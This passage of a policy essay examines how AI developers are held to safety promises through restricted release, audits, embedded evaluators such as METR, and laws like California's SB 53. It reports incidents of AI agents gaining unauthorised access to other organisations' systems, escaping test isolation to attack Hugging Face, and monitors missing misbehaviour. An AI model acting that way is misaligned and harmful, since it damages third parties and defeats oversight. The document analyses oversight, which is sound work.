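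The department took 22 days to suspend Cruise and six to restrict Waymo, while the FDA took about four years to remove Makena after its failed trial. Acting quickly is easier with driverless cars because they fail in public and passengers can take another car. It was also easier because the department could restrict clearly defined activities while allowing others. An AI regulator could look for similar divisions, such as barring a model from acting as an agent on the open internet while leaving it available for conversation.

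### Releasing to vetted users first

Some developers set conditions on access themselves at launch. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to anyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 is open only to cybersecurity and biomedical research organisations that apply and pass Anthropic's vetting. Defenders can use Mythos to find flaws in their own systems, while an anonymous attacker has to get past Fable's safeguards.

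Restricted release has a cautious default, since access stays narrow if nobody does anything. Its weakness is that Anthropic, which earns money from every customer it lets in, also decides who qualifies, what evidence would justify opening Mythos to more people, and whether that evidence has arrived. Nothing would stop it from widening access one plausible applicant at a time until the vetting meant very little.

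The US government has sometimes judged the risk too, as when it told Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 temporarily. A government order is harder to ignore than a company's own policy, but without a published standard, outsiders could not tell whether the restrictions ended because the risk had fallen or because the pressure to release had grown. A better condition would state in advance what evidence is required for wider access. Anthropic could promise, for instance, to open Mythos further only after outside testers had spent a set number of hours trying and failing to misuse it through a vetted customer's account.

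| Arrangement | Who judges | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated drug approval | The FDA | The drug stays on sale |
| Change control plan | The maker, within limits the FDA approved | The device stays as it is |
| OpenAI's restructuring | The attorneys general, or a court | The new structure stays |
| Waymo's freeway driving | California's Department of Motor Vehicles | The cars stay off freeways |
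| Claude Mythos | Anthropic, at times the US government | Access stays restricted |

### The case against conditions

Conditions take money and time to meet, which can hurt people who need the product. Drug companies and patient advocates made this argument about the 2022 reform in Citeline's *Confirmatory Studies For Rare Diseases Shouldn’t Need To Start Before Accelerated Approval*. They argued that if every company must start its second trial before approval, some will have to invest heavily in a surrogate measure that the FDA may reject, and might drop the drug instead. Waymo can make a similar argument. By its own analysis, its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, so sending passengers back to human drivers could cause injuries as well as prevent them. But that figure covers all its driving and doesn't show that its cars can handle a closed freeway lane.

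The condition should fit the risk. The FDA can require an early start but doesn't have to, and it made an exception for a tropical disease vaccine in 2023. The drawback of this flexibility is that every company will argue that it deserves an exception.

Strict conditions can also shift approvals to a less demanding route. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study of adult cancer drugs over two decades. Most of the FDA's decisions were regular approvals for expanded uses that relied on surrogate measures. This isn't necessarily lax, since some surrogates are well established, but regular approval doesn't carry the same duty to confirm the benefit as accelerated approval. An AI developer facing conditions on "new models" would have a similar reason to describe its next model as an update.

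The most serious objection to conditional approval is that regulators won't withdraw something people rely on, and that everyone knows it. Even a company can find withdrawal difficult. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested so strongly that it restored the model for paying customers within days. A regulator that expects to be able to revoke an approval later may also accept weaker evidence now, and then find that it can't revoke the approval.

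Narrowing a permission partly addresses this because most customers keep most of what they had, as the Waymo case shows. Organizations other than the regulator can also add pressure. According to the USC Schaeffer Center (2025), Medicare restricted coverage of some drugs with accelerated approval, which reduced sales of drugs whose benefits were unconfirmed while they remained legal. Large customers of AI companies could apply similar pressure by writing the condition into their contracts.

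Neither remedy helps much if the duty falls due after a newer model has replaced the old one. The regulator could then attach the unfinished duty to the newer model. If Larkspur still owed the results of its filter tests when it applied to release its next model, the regulator could enforce the duty by refusing the new application, which would take nothing away from existing users.

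## Audits after release

A condition on an approval works only if someone finds out whether the developer is meeting it. A post-release audit is an outside check of whether the developer's safety claims and promises still hold once a model is in use. METR published at least five reviews and assessments of Anthropic's safety claims between March and November 2026, all of which depended on access that Anthropic chose to give.

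### How an audit works

Suppose Larkspur, the invented company with the biology filter, wrote in its system card that staff read every flagged conversation within a day. Nine months after release, an auditor wants to know whether they still do.

1. *Choose the claim.* This one is easy to check, because each record either meets it or doesn't. If Larkspur had written "our monitoring is robust", the two sides would end up arguing about the word.
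2. *Obtain access.* The auditor needs the log of flags, the times at which staff read each conversation, and permission to question the analysts. A summary from management isn't enough, since managers may sincerely believe that the old routine is still running.
3. *Sample.* The auditor draws conversations at random from the log. If staff missed 1% of them, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one. A sample of 300 has a 95% chance.
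4. *Test.* The log contains only what the filter caught. The auditor therefore also sends dangerous requests from an ordinary account and sees whether anyone reacts.
5. *Report.* The auditor publishes the findings, the size of the sample and a list of what Larkspur withheld.
6. *Follow up.* Larkspur says it has fixed the problem, and the auditor comes back to check.

AI developers seldom make claims as clear as Larkspur's. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that the science doesn't yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and nobody has a settled way to measure it. She is right about claims such as "the risk is low", but auditors can already check many of the more mundane things that slip after a release, such as how many flags staff read or how strict a filter is. Anthropic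 has given auditors a useful baseline by promising to keep its practices consistent with each risk report, or else to track and report noteworthy changes.

A large audit can still miss incidents if the set of transcripts it searches is incomplete. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while assembling files for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

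METR's involvement therefore helped uncover an incident before METR's staff had read the files. The wider search is reassuring, but Anthropic relied on Claude to judge Claude's conduct, so an outside auditor would want to check a sample of those judgments by hand.

### Documents, safeguards and decisions

Auditors who examine a company's documents check whether its evidence supports its conclusions. To review Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR read redacted passages and a draft internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and had counted one missing response as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own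 tests of the model.

METR also reviewed both the original report and a version with the corrections it expected Anthropic to publish, and promised a further review if the public text differed materially. METR (2026) had made the same promise in March about a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Without such a promise, a company could get a favourable review of one text and publish another.

A document can describe a safeguard accurately without showing how easily someone could get past it. In October, METR reported finding several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a pilot stress test (Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026)). Such audits are the most direct way to find out whether safeguards have weakened since release.

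Auditing a decision means finding out who approved it, what they had read and whether they followed the company's rules. At Larkspur, the auditor would ask who raised the filter's threshold and whether that person had seen the test results. Anthropic's policy calls for an outside reviewer to check, roughly once a year, whether the company followed its main procedures. The review doesn't cover "substantive outcomes", so Anthropic could complete every step, accept a bad argument and still pass.

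### How long a lapse goes unnoticed

Suppose audits come every T months, and each has a probability d of finding a lapse that exists at the time. A lapse begins, on average, halfway between two audits, so the first chance to find it comes after T/2 months. Finding it takes 1/d audits on average, which adds 1/d − 1 further intervals. The average time before someone finds the lapse is therefore

T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

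| Audits | Chance that each finds the lapse | Average time before discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 50% | 18 months |
| Yearly | 100% | 6 months |
| Quarterly | 50% | 4.5 months |
| Weekly, by someone on site | 10% | About 2 months |

Quarterly audits that each miss half of all lapses still find them sooner, on average, than a yearly audit that misses none. If the yearly audit also misses half, quarterly audits are faster on average as long as each catches more than about 15% of lapses.

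Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and released Fable 5.2 ten weeks later. At that pace, a company would release seven or eight models during an 18-month lapse and about two during a 4.5-month lapse. Illinois law requires yearly audits starting in 2028.

The formula is optimistic in treating each audit as independent. An auditor who works from the same incomplete list every quarter will miss the same transcripts each time. Changing the sampling method, or occasionally the auditor, would help. Surprise visits would also help, given that hospitals improve while inspectors are present.

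### METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, posed little risk of catastrophe in high-stakes settings, where people rely on models heavily and give them access to sensitive systems. It breaks the argument into eight claims. One is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, so they could not do much harm unnoticed. Another is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist in a model without Anthropic knowing. Others concern monitoring and blocking, which Anthropic expected to prevent much of the harm if it was wrong about the models.

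Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Some examples that Anthropic had included in the internal version but left out of the public one made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

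METR's reason for agreeing matters more than its agreement. A company can keep a safeguard from one model to the next, but it is trying to make each model more capable. If limited capability is the main thing keeping the risk low, the conclusion gets weaker as models improve, even if nobody loosens a filter or rewrites a policy. The review also came out 14 weeks after July 15, the cutoff date for the models the report covered, and Anthropic had already launched a successor by then.

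The finding about monitoring is a good argument for outside review, because the public report alone gave too favourable a picture. But the reviewers could not describe the examples, so the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic on this point.

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after hearing from the company, but none to their conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing such a critical review to be published. Still, a company's right to veto makes every favourable review less informative, because readers can't know whether the company blocked an unfavourable one.

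METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, covers another section of the same report, this time with extensive access to internal data. It again agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The company had publicly said the speed-up was below that threshold.

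### When Anthropic's policy requires an outside review

Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report on a model past its AI research threshold, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand one in other cases. The company has reportedly met the threshold, so the rule could apply for the first time to its next risk report, which is due by February 2027.

Anthropic picks the reviewer after consulting its board, and the trust must approve the choice. The reviewer must know how safety tests can mislead, for example because a model behaves well only in situations that look like training. A team is unsuitable if its revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be relatives, partners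 or housemates of anyone who works there.

The reviewer gets the risk report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic may withhold material from the reviewer only for legal reasons, not just because it is sensitive. The reviewer assesses the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions, and says whether any redaction hides the basis for a disagreement.

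These rules are good for getting an honest opinion, but the reviewer normally receives the report only after the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy have approved it. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may require this later. The review procedure does not oblige Anthropic to change course if the reviewer disagrees.

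### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

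Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into. Anthropic and other companies have also signed a White House accord pledging to partner with independent auditors or evaluators. This pledge is weaker than a commitment to embed evaluators, since a partner might only see documents. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's essay, but their responses don't commit them to any action.

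Six METR employees now have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes the terms of publication, which differ from the terms for METR's other work in the same weeks.

| METR's work | What METR can see | Anthropic's power over publication |
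|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, October 20 | The internal risk report | Veto and redaction |
| Research assessments, November 5 | The private report and extensive internal data | Redaction of anything not already public |
| Embedded team, from October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | No veto; redaction in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture |

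The embedded team may also say in public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

In 2025, Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve safety frameworks they studied included a promise not to interfere with outside findings. Anthropic's policy now comes close to such a promise. It lets reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. This permission covers only reviews under the policy's formal procedure, which is how METR could still be working under a veto in October.

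Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the comparison with banks ignores that bank supervision works because the government requires it and backs it with large fines. Without that backing, he argues, companies capture the people who monitor them. He compares embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

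The record so far supports part of this. METR has published findings unflattering to Anthropic, so an evaluator that can't impose penalties can still inform people. But METR can't make Anthropic do anything about those findings, and Karpf is right that information alone binds nobody. A regulator, a court or a large customer has to act on it. The Enron comparison helps his case less than it seems to, because American law already required Enron to have an outside auditor, and Arthur Andersen failed in that role while taking large fees from Enron.

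### Money, secrecy and the fear of losing access

Anthropic is funding Accenture's evaluation work. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. When it announced the investment, Anthropic said the money should come from pooled or government funds, which don't yet exist. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally, and Accenture doesn't seem to meet them comfortably.

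Every large developer could pay into a common fund, and a separate body could choose each developer's evaluator. A developer could then no longer reward a lenient evaluator with another contract.

The company could still offer jobs to the evaluator's staff. Karpf notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level positions that pay around $400,000 a year, and predicts that evaluators who earn a fifth of what their neighbours do will eventually apply. A waiting period before an evaluator may join the company would address this, but it would also make evaluators harder to recruit.

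Friendships are another problem in such a small field. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the independence rules for accountants, who can't audit people they have lived with or dated. Anthropic has similar rules for formal reviewers, but they exclude only the individuals concerned, not the whole organisation. That seems a sensible compromise while so few people can do the work.

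Confidentiality limits even an independent evaluator, as Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's November assessment of its research pace showed. METR was free to state its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Any auditor could easily do the same, so that readers know how much they are taking on trust. METR began the assessment about two months before Anthropic announced the embedded team's narrower redaction terms, and it is unclear whether those terms would have allowed METR to disclose more.

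Gyges's most serious charge is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. An evaluator that publishes a harsh finding risks losing the access it needs for future evaluations, so it has a reason to soften the wording even if nobody asks it to. This matters little while everyone agrees that the risk is low, but it will matter when an evaluator believes a model is dangerous and the company wants to release it.

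A contract could reduce the risk by fixing the period of access in advance and letting the evaluator publish the reason if the company ends it early. A law that guaranteed access would reduce the risk further. Stanciuc points out that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or must report, so even a cooperative company can set the terms to suit itself.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all accepted an outside assessment on a common timetable when they joined the one-month pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. A company that withdrew from a shared exercise would stand out more than one that quietly ended a private contract. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives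 Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). With repeatable tests, if one evaluator lost its access or softened its findings, another could run the same tests and compare the results.

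## Laws that hold developers to their published frameworks

An outside evaluator can report that a developer has stopped keeping a safety promise, but only someone with legal power can force the developer to keep it. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. New York and Illinois will do the same from the start of 2027, and the European Union has a broader law with much larger fines. The state laws make it risky for a company to break a published promise, but leave it largely free to weaken the promise first.

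### How a framework becomes binding in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has the full text. The law applies to anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must:

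1. *Publish a framework.* It has to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, security of the weights and the risks of using models inside the company.
2. *Follow it.* Failing to comply with its own framework is a violation in itself.
3. *Explain changes.* The developer reviews the framework every year. Within 30 days of a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification.
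4. *Report.* It publishes a summary of its risk assessments no later than the release of a new or substantially modified model. It also sends the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
5. *Not mislead.* It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

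Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify each redaction and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could later use that text to check whether a redaction hid a broken commitment.

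The reporting duty closes some gaps that companies used in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental" weeks before publishing the model's first safety report. Under California's SB 53, letting outsiders use a model counts as deploying it, whatever the developer calls the release. The law makes an exception for outsiders who mainly develop or evaluate the model, but this would hardly cover hundreds of millions of free users. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, but SB 53 defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them. The law was already in force when xAI launched Grok 4.5 without a safety report in July 2026, so the launch appears to be a violation if the model was above the computing threshold.

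### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act follows the Californian model but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has already opened registration for large developers. The EU's AI Act instead directly requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply, which includes writing a safety framework. Companies that decline to sign the code, as Meta did, must show the European Commission that they comply by other means.

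| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Changing the framework | Publish the change and a justification within 30 days | As in California | Signatories log the reasons and send the new text to the EU's AI Office within five business days |
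| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

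Illinois's SB 315 resembles the other two state laws and also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its main addition is a requirement that large frontier developers undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in any state. California only requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, so a developer could comply by explaining that it seldom uses them.

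### Weakening a framework lawfully

California's SB 53 mostly lets a company weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and a reason. The law doesn't require the reason to be good, the replacement to be equally strong, or anyone outside the company to agree. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

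A company's freedom to revise its framework has some limits. The framework must still address all ten subjects, so a company can't delete its thresholds without replacing them. A false justification could count as a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. The duty to justify "that modification" might also force companies to be more specific about what they changed. Zhu found that companies' accounts of their revisions often failed to identify the material changes, and an Attorney General could reasonably argue that a general note about "streamlining" does not justify any of those changes.

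Larkspur, the invented company with the biology filter, illustrates how little these limits might matter. It replaced its rule on outside testing with a vaguer one weeks before releasing the model. Under SB 53 it would only have to add a justification, and it could say that its second automated filter makes outside testing less necessary. That is a poor reason, but if Larkspur sincerely believes it, the release would be lawful.

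The law also gives companies 30 days to publish a change to their framework, so a company could change a rule on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the change four weeks later. California could argue that the published version binds the company until it publishes another, since Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* shows the duties to comply and to publish in the same sentence, but the wording doesn't settle the question. Requiring notice 30 days before a change takes effect would settle it and give outsiders time to object, though emergencies would need an exception.

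A company can also keep its stronger promises out of the document that binds it, and a law that punishes broken promises gives it a reason to do so. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework and, since May 2026, a separate Frontier Governance Framework written for regulators. Anthropic published a compliance framework for California in December 2025, two months before it dropped the unilateral pause from its separate Responsible Scaling Policy. If only the compliance document counts as the framework under SB 53, California had no authority over that major change.

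Some laws set a minimum standard that the company can't amend. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required safety testing of some models before release. OpenAI and other large technology companies opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The EU sets a vague minimum by requiring companies to reduce serious risks. If a company weakens its framework, the Commission can still ask whether the new version does enough to meet that duty, whereas California's current law would test whether the company followed the new version.

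A fixed minimum can also be wrong. A law written in 2023 might have required tests that no longer measure anything, and companies would have had to keep running them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gives this as the reason Anthropic first supported laws that required only transparency. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for "more serious and binding regulation". A legislature could combine a legal minimum for the worst risks with enforceable company frameworks for everything beyond that minimum.

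### Eight minutes of revenue

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate, it takes in California's maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, about every eight minutes. If delaying a release by a week cost the company only 1% of that week's revenue of about $1.3 billion, it would lose about $13 million. That is thirteen times the fine, so a company whose only reason to wait was the fine would release the model.

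The EU's maximum fine is much larger. Anthropic's annual revenue would be $68 billion at its third-quarter pace, and 3% of that is about $2 billion, or 11 days' revenue. The Commission would rarely impose the maximum, but even a tenth of it would be about 200 times California's cap.

California's SB 53 leaves other laws in force, so conduct that draws a fine under it can also lead to a second case with larger penalties. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal messages and explain its decisions under oath. Other states may act too. On August 4, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, several state attorneys general sent it a letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They faulted OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment was actually isolated. If a publicly traded company were found to have misled the state about safety, the finding would also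 make investor lawsuits more likely.

These penalties are large but uncertain, because they depend on someone detecting the violation and an official choosing to act. A modest fine that the state always imposed promptly might change behaviour more than a large one it never imposed.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

SB 53 had its first public test within six weeks of taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence the model reached that threshold but could not rule it out. The framework requires extra safeguards for such models, meant to stop them from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new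 AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that its Safety Advisory Group agreed. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for autonomous work.

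The dispute is about whether the autonomy condition was part of the framework from the start. If it was, OpenAI complied, provided its tests were sound. If OpenAI instead added the condition in the system card released with the model, it materially changed the framework just when the old rule applied, and did not present this as a change. The Midas Project reasonably argues that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

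California has not announced a finding. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Declining to comment may help keep an inquiry fair, but other developers still don't know whether they may resolve an ambiguity in their own favour at launch.

OpenAI's defence became harder to reuse in July, when its agents worked independently for days during the attack on Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models* that Johnston had asked where the safeguards were now. The later models' autonomy doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was also autonomous. But GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, had the same High cybersecurity rating, so it seems to have needed the safeguards on OpenAI's own reading of the rule.

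In September the Midas Project made a second allegation, which is easier to check. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promised to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the newer Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices fit specific regulations.

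That reply is weaker than the one in February, because readers can see whether a system card contains a tier without any test result or expert judgment. The Preparedness Framework also has no category for loss of control, the risk that the July incident had just made prominent. OpenAI might have assigned tiers privately, but SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of the assessments they make under their framework and their results. If California counted each of the three releases as one violation, the maximum fine would be $3 million.

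### California's lawsuit rests on older laws

When California sued OpenAI on November 16, it cited the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law on the first page of the complaint and did not cite SB 53. In September, the Attorney General had announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, then subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

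The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and a company's safety promises can be used as evidence under it. In the complaint, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If a court agrees, OpenAI will be liable for misleading people, whether or not its promises were binding under SB 53.

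The nuisance claim concerns the danger posed by OpenAI's experiments. The state argues that people with a computer on the internet should not have to pay for protection against them. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state wants money and a court order to stop the risky activities. Such an order could change how OpenAI trains and tests its models, but a $1 million fine would not.

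The older Unfair Competition Law could lead to larger penalties than SB 53. Its maximum of $2,500 per violation is far below SB 53's cap, but a court can count violations by the number of people affected. If a court found that OpenAI had misled 400,000 customers and imposed the maximum for each, the total would be $1 billion. This is only an illustration, since judges have wide discretion over both the count and the amount.

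According to The Next Web, the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or the results of a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as serious harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The state would have had to argue over each of those conditions. The EU's code has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which has a five-day deadline and applies even if nobody is hurt.

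In August, OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap by requiring monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack fits that description well. OpenAI's agents also compromised the company's own systems. The proposed monitoring would not cover agents that do only that, but OpenAI separately asked for stronger security rules throughout development.

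OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, and its request for more regulation met some suspicion. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the new costs could form a "moat" against smaller competitors, though he also thought the protections might be needed (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). If the revenue threshold stays at $500 million, it would address much of his concern about smaller competitors, since start-ups below it could be exempt.

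Florida also sued without a law on AI frameworks. On June 1 its attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over allegedly deceptive practices in the launch of ChatGPT (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Private groups can't sue for penalties under SB 53, but on November 12 a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued to halt further development at five leading AI companies (LAist, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Courts hearing these suits may reach different conclusions about what AI companies owe the public under general law.

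### Legal duties can erode too

Legislators can postpone or weaken a duty just as a company can. The EU's AI Act was due to impose strict requirements on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2, 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on July 27, delayed those requirements to December 2, 2027, and the requirements for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

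The five questions for telling erosion from learning apply here too. The EU gave notice and explained that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. Outsiders can compare the old and new texts. But the postponement came just before the old rule would have applied, and nothing equivalent covers the 16-month gap. The reason is fair, but companies also learn from the missed standards deadline that not being ready can get them more time.

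The postponement did not affect the duties on the most powerful general-purpose models. The same amendment made the Act stricter in one respect by banning AI "nudification" apps from December 2, 2026, and no company can amend that ban by publishing a justification. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) marks the start of the ban, less than a year after users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs.

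New York weakened its law before it took effect. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after agreeing on amendments with legislators. The amendments cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and brought the text much closer to California's law, which has no such ban.

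The biggest threat to the state laws is federal preemption, in which Congress overrides them. In 2025, supporters of preemption tried to block state regulation of AI without passing federal rules to replace it, and the Senate rejected the attempt 99 to 1. The Trump administration has kept trying to stop states from acting alone. SB 53 would stop applying as soon as federal law preempted it, because its own terms provide for that. A weak federal law could therefore end a developer's duty to follow its framework without a vote in the California legislature.

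There is a reasonable case for a single national rule. A company that has to follow fifty states' laws may spend more on lawyers than on safety, and those laws could contradict each other. So far the contradictions are small, since New York and Illinois largely copied California's law. OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that later become the national standard.

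### Amodei's five principles and Anthropic's leaked bill

On November 30, Amodei proposed that federal law on frontier AI should have at least five elements:

1. *Risk assessments.* Developers would have to assess the risks of the models they release, as some state laws already require.
2. *Testing and auditing.* In June he had called for outside tests of cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for a government power to block unsafe models.
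3. *Embedded evaluators.* Other frontier companies would have to host them, as Anthropic already does.
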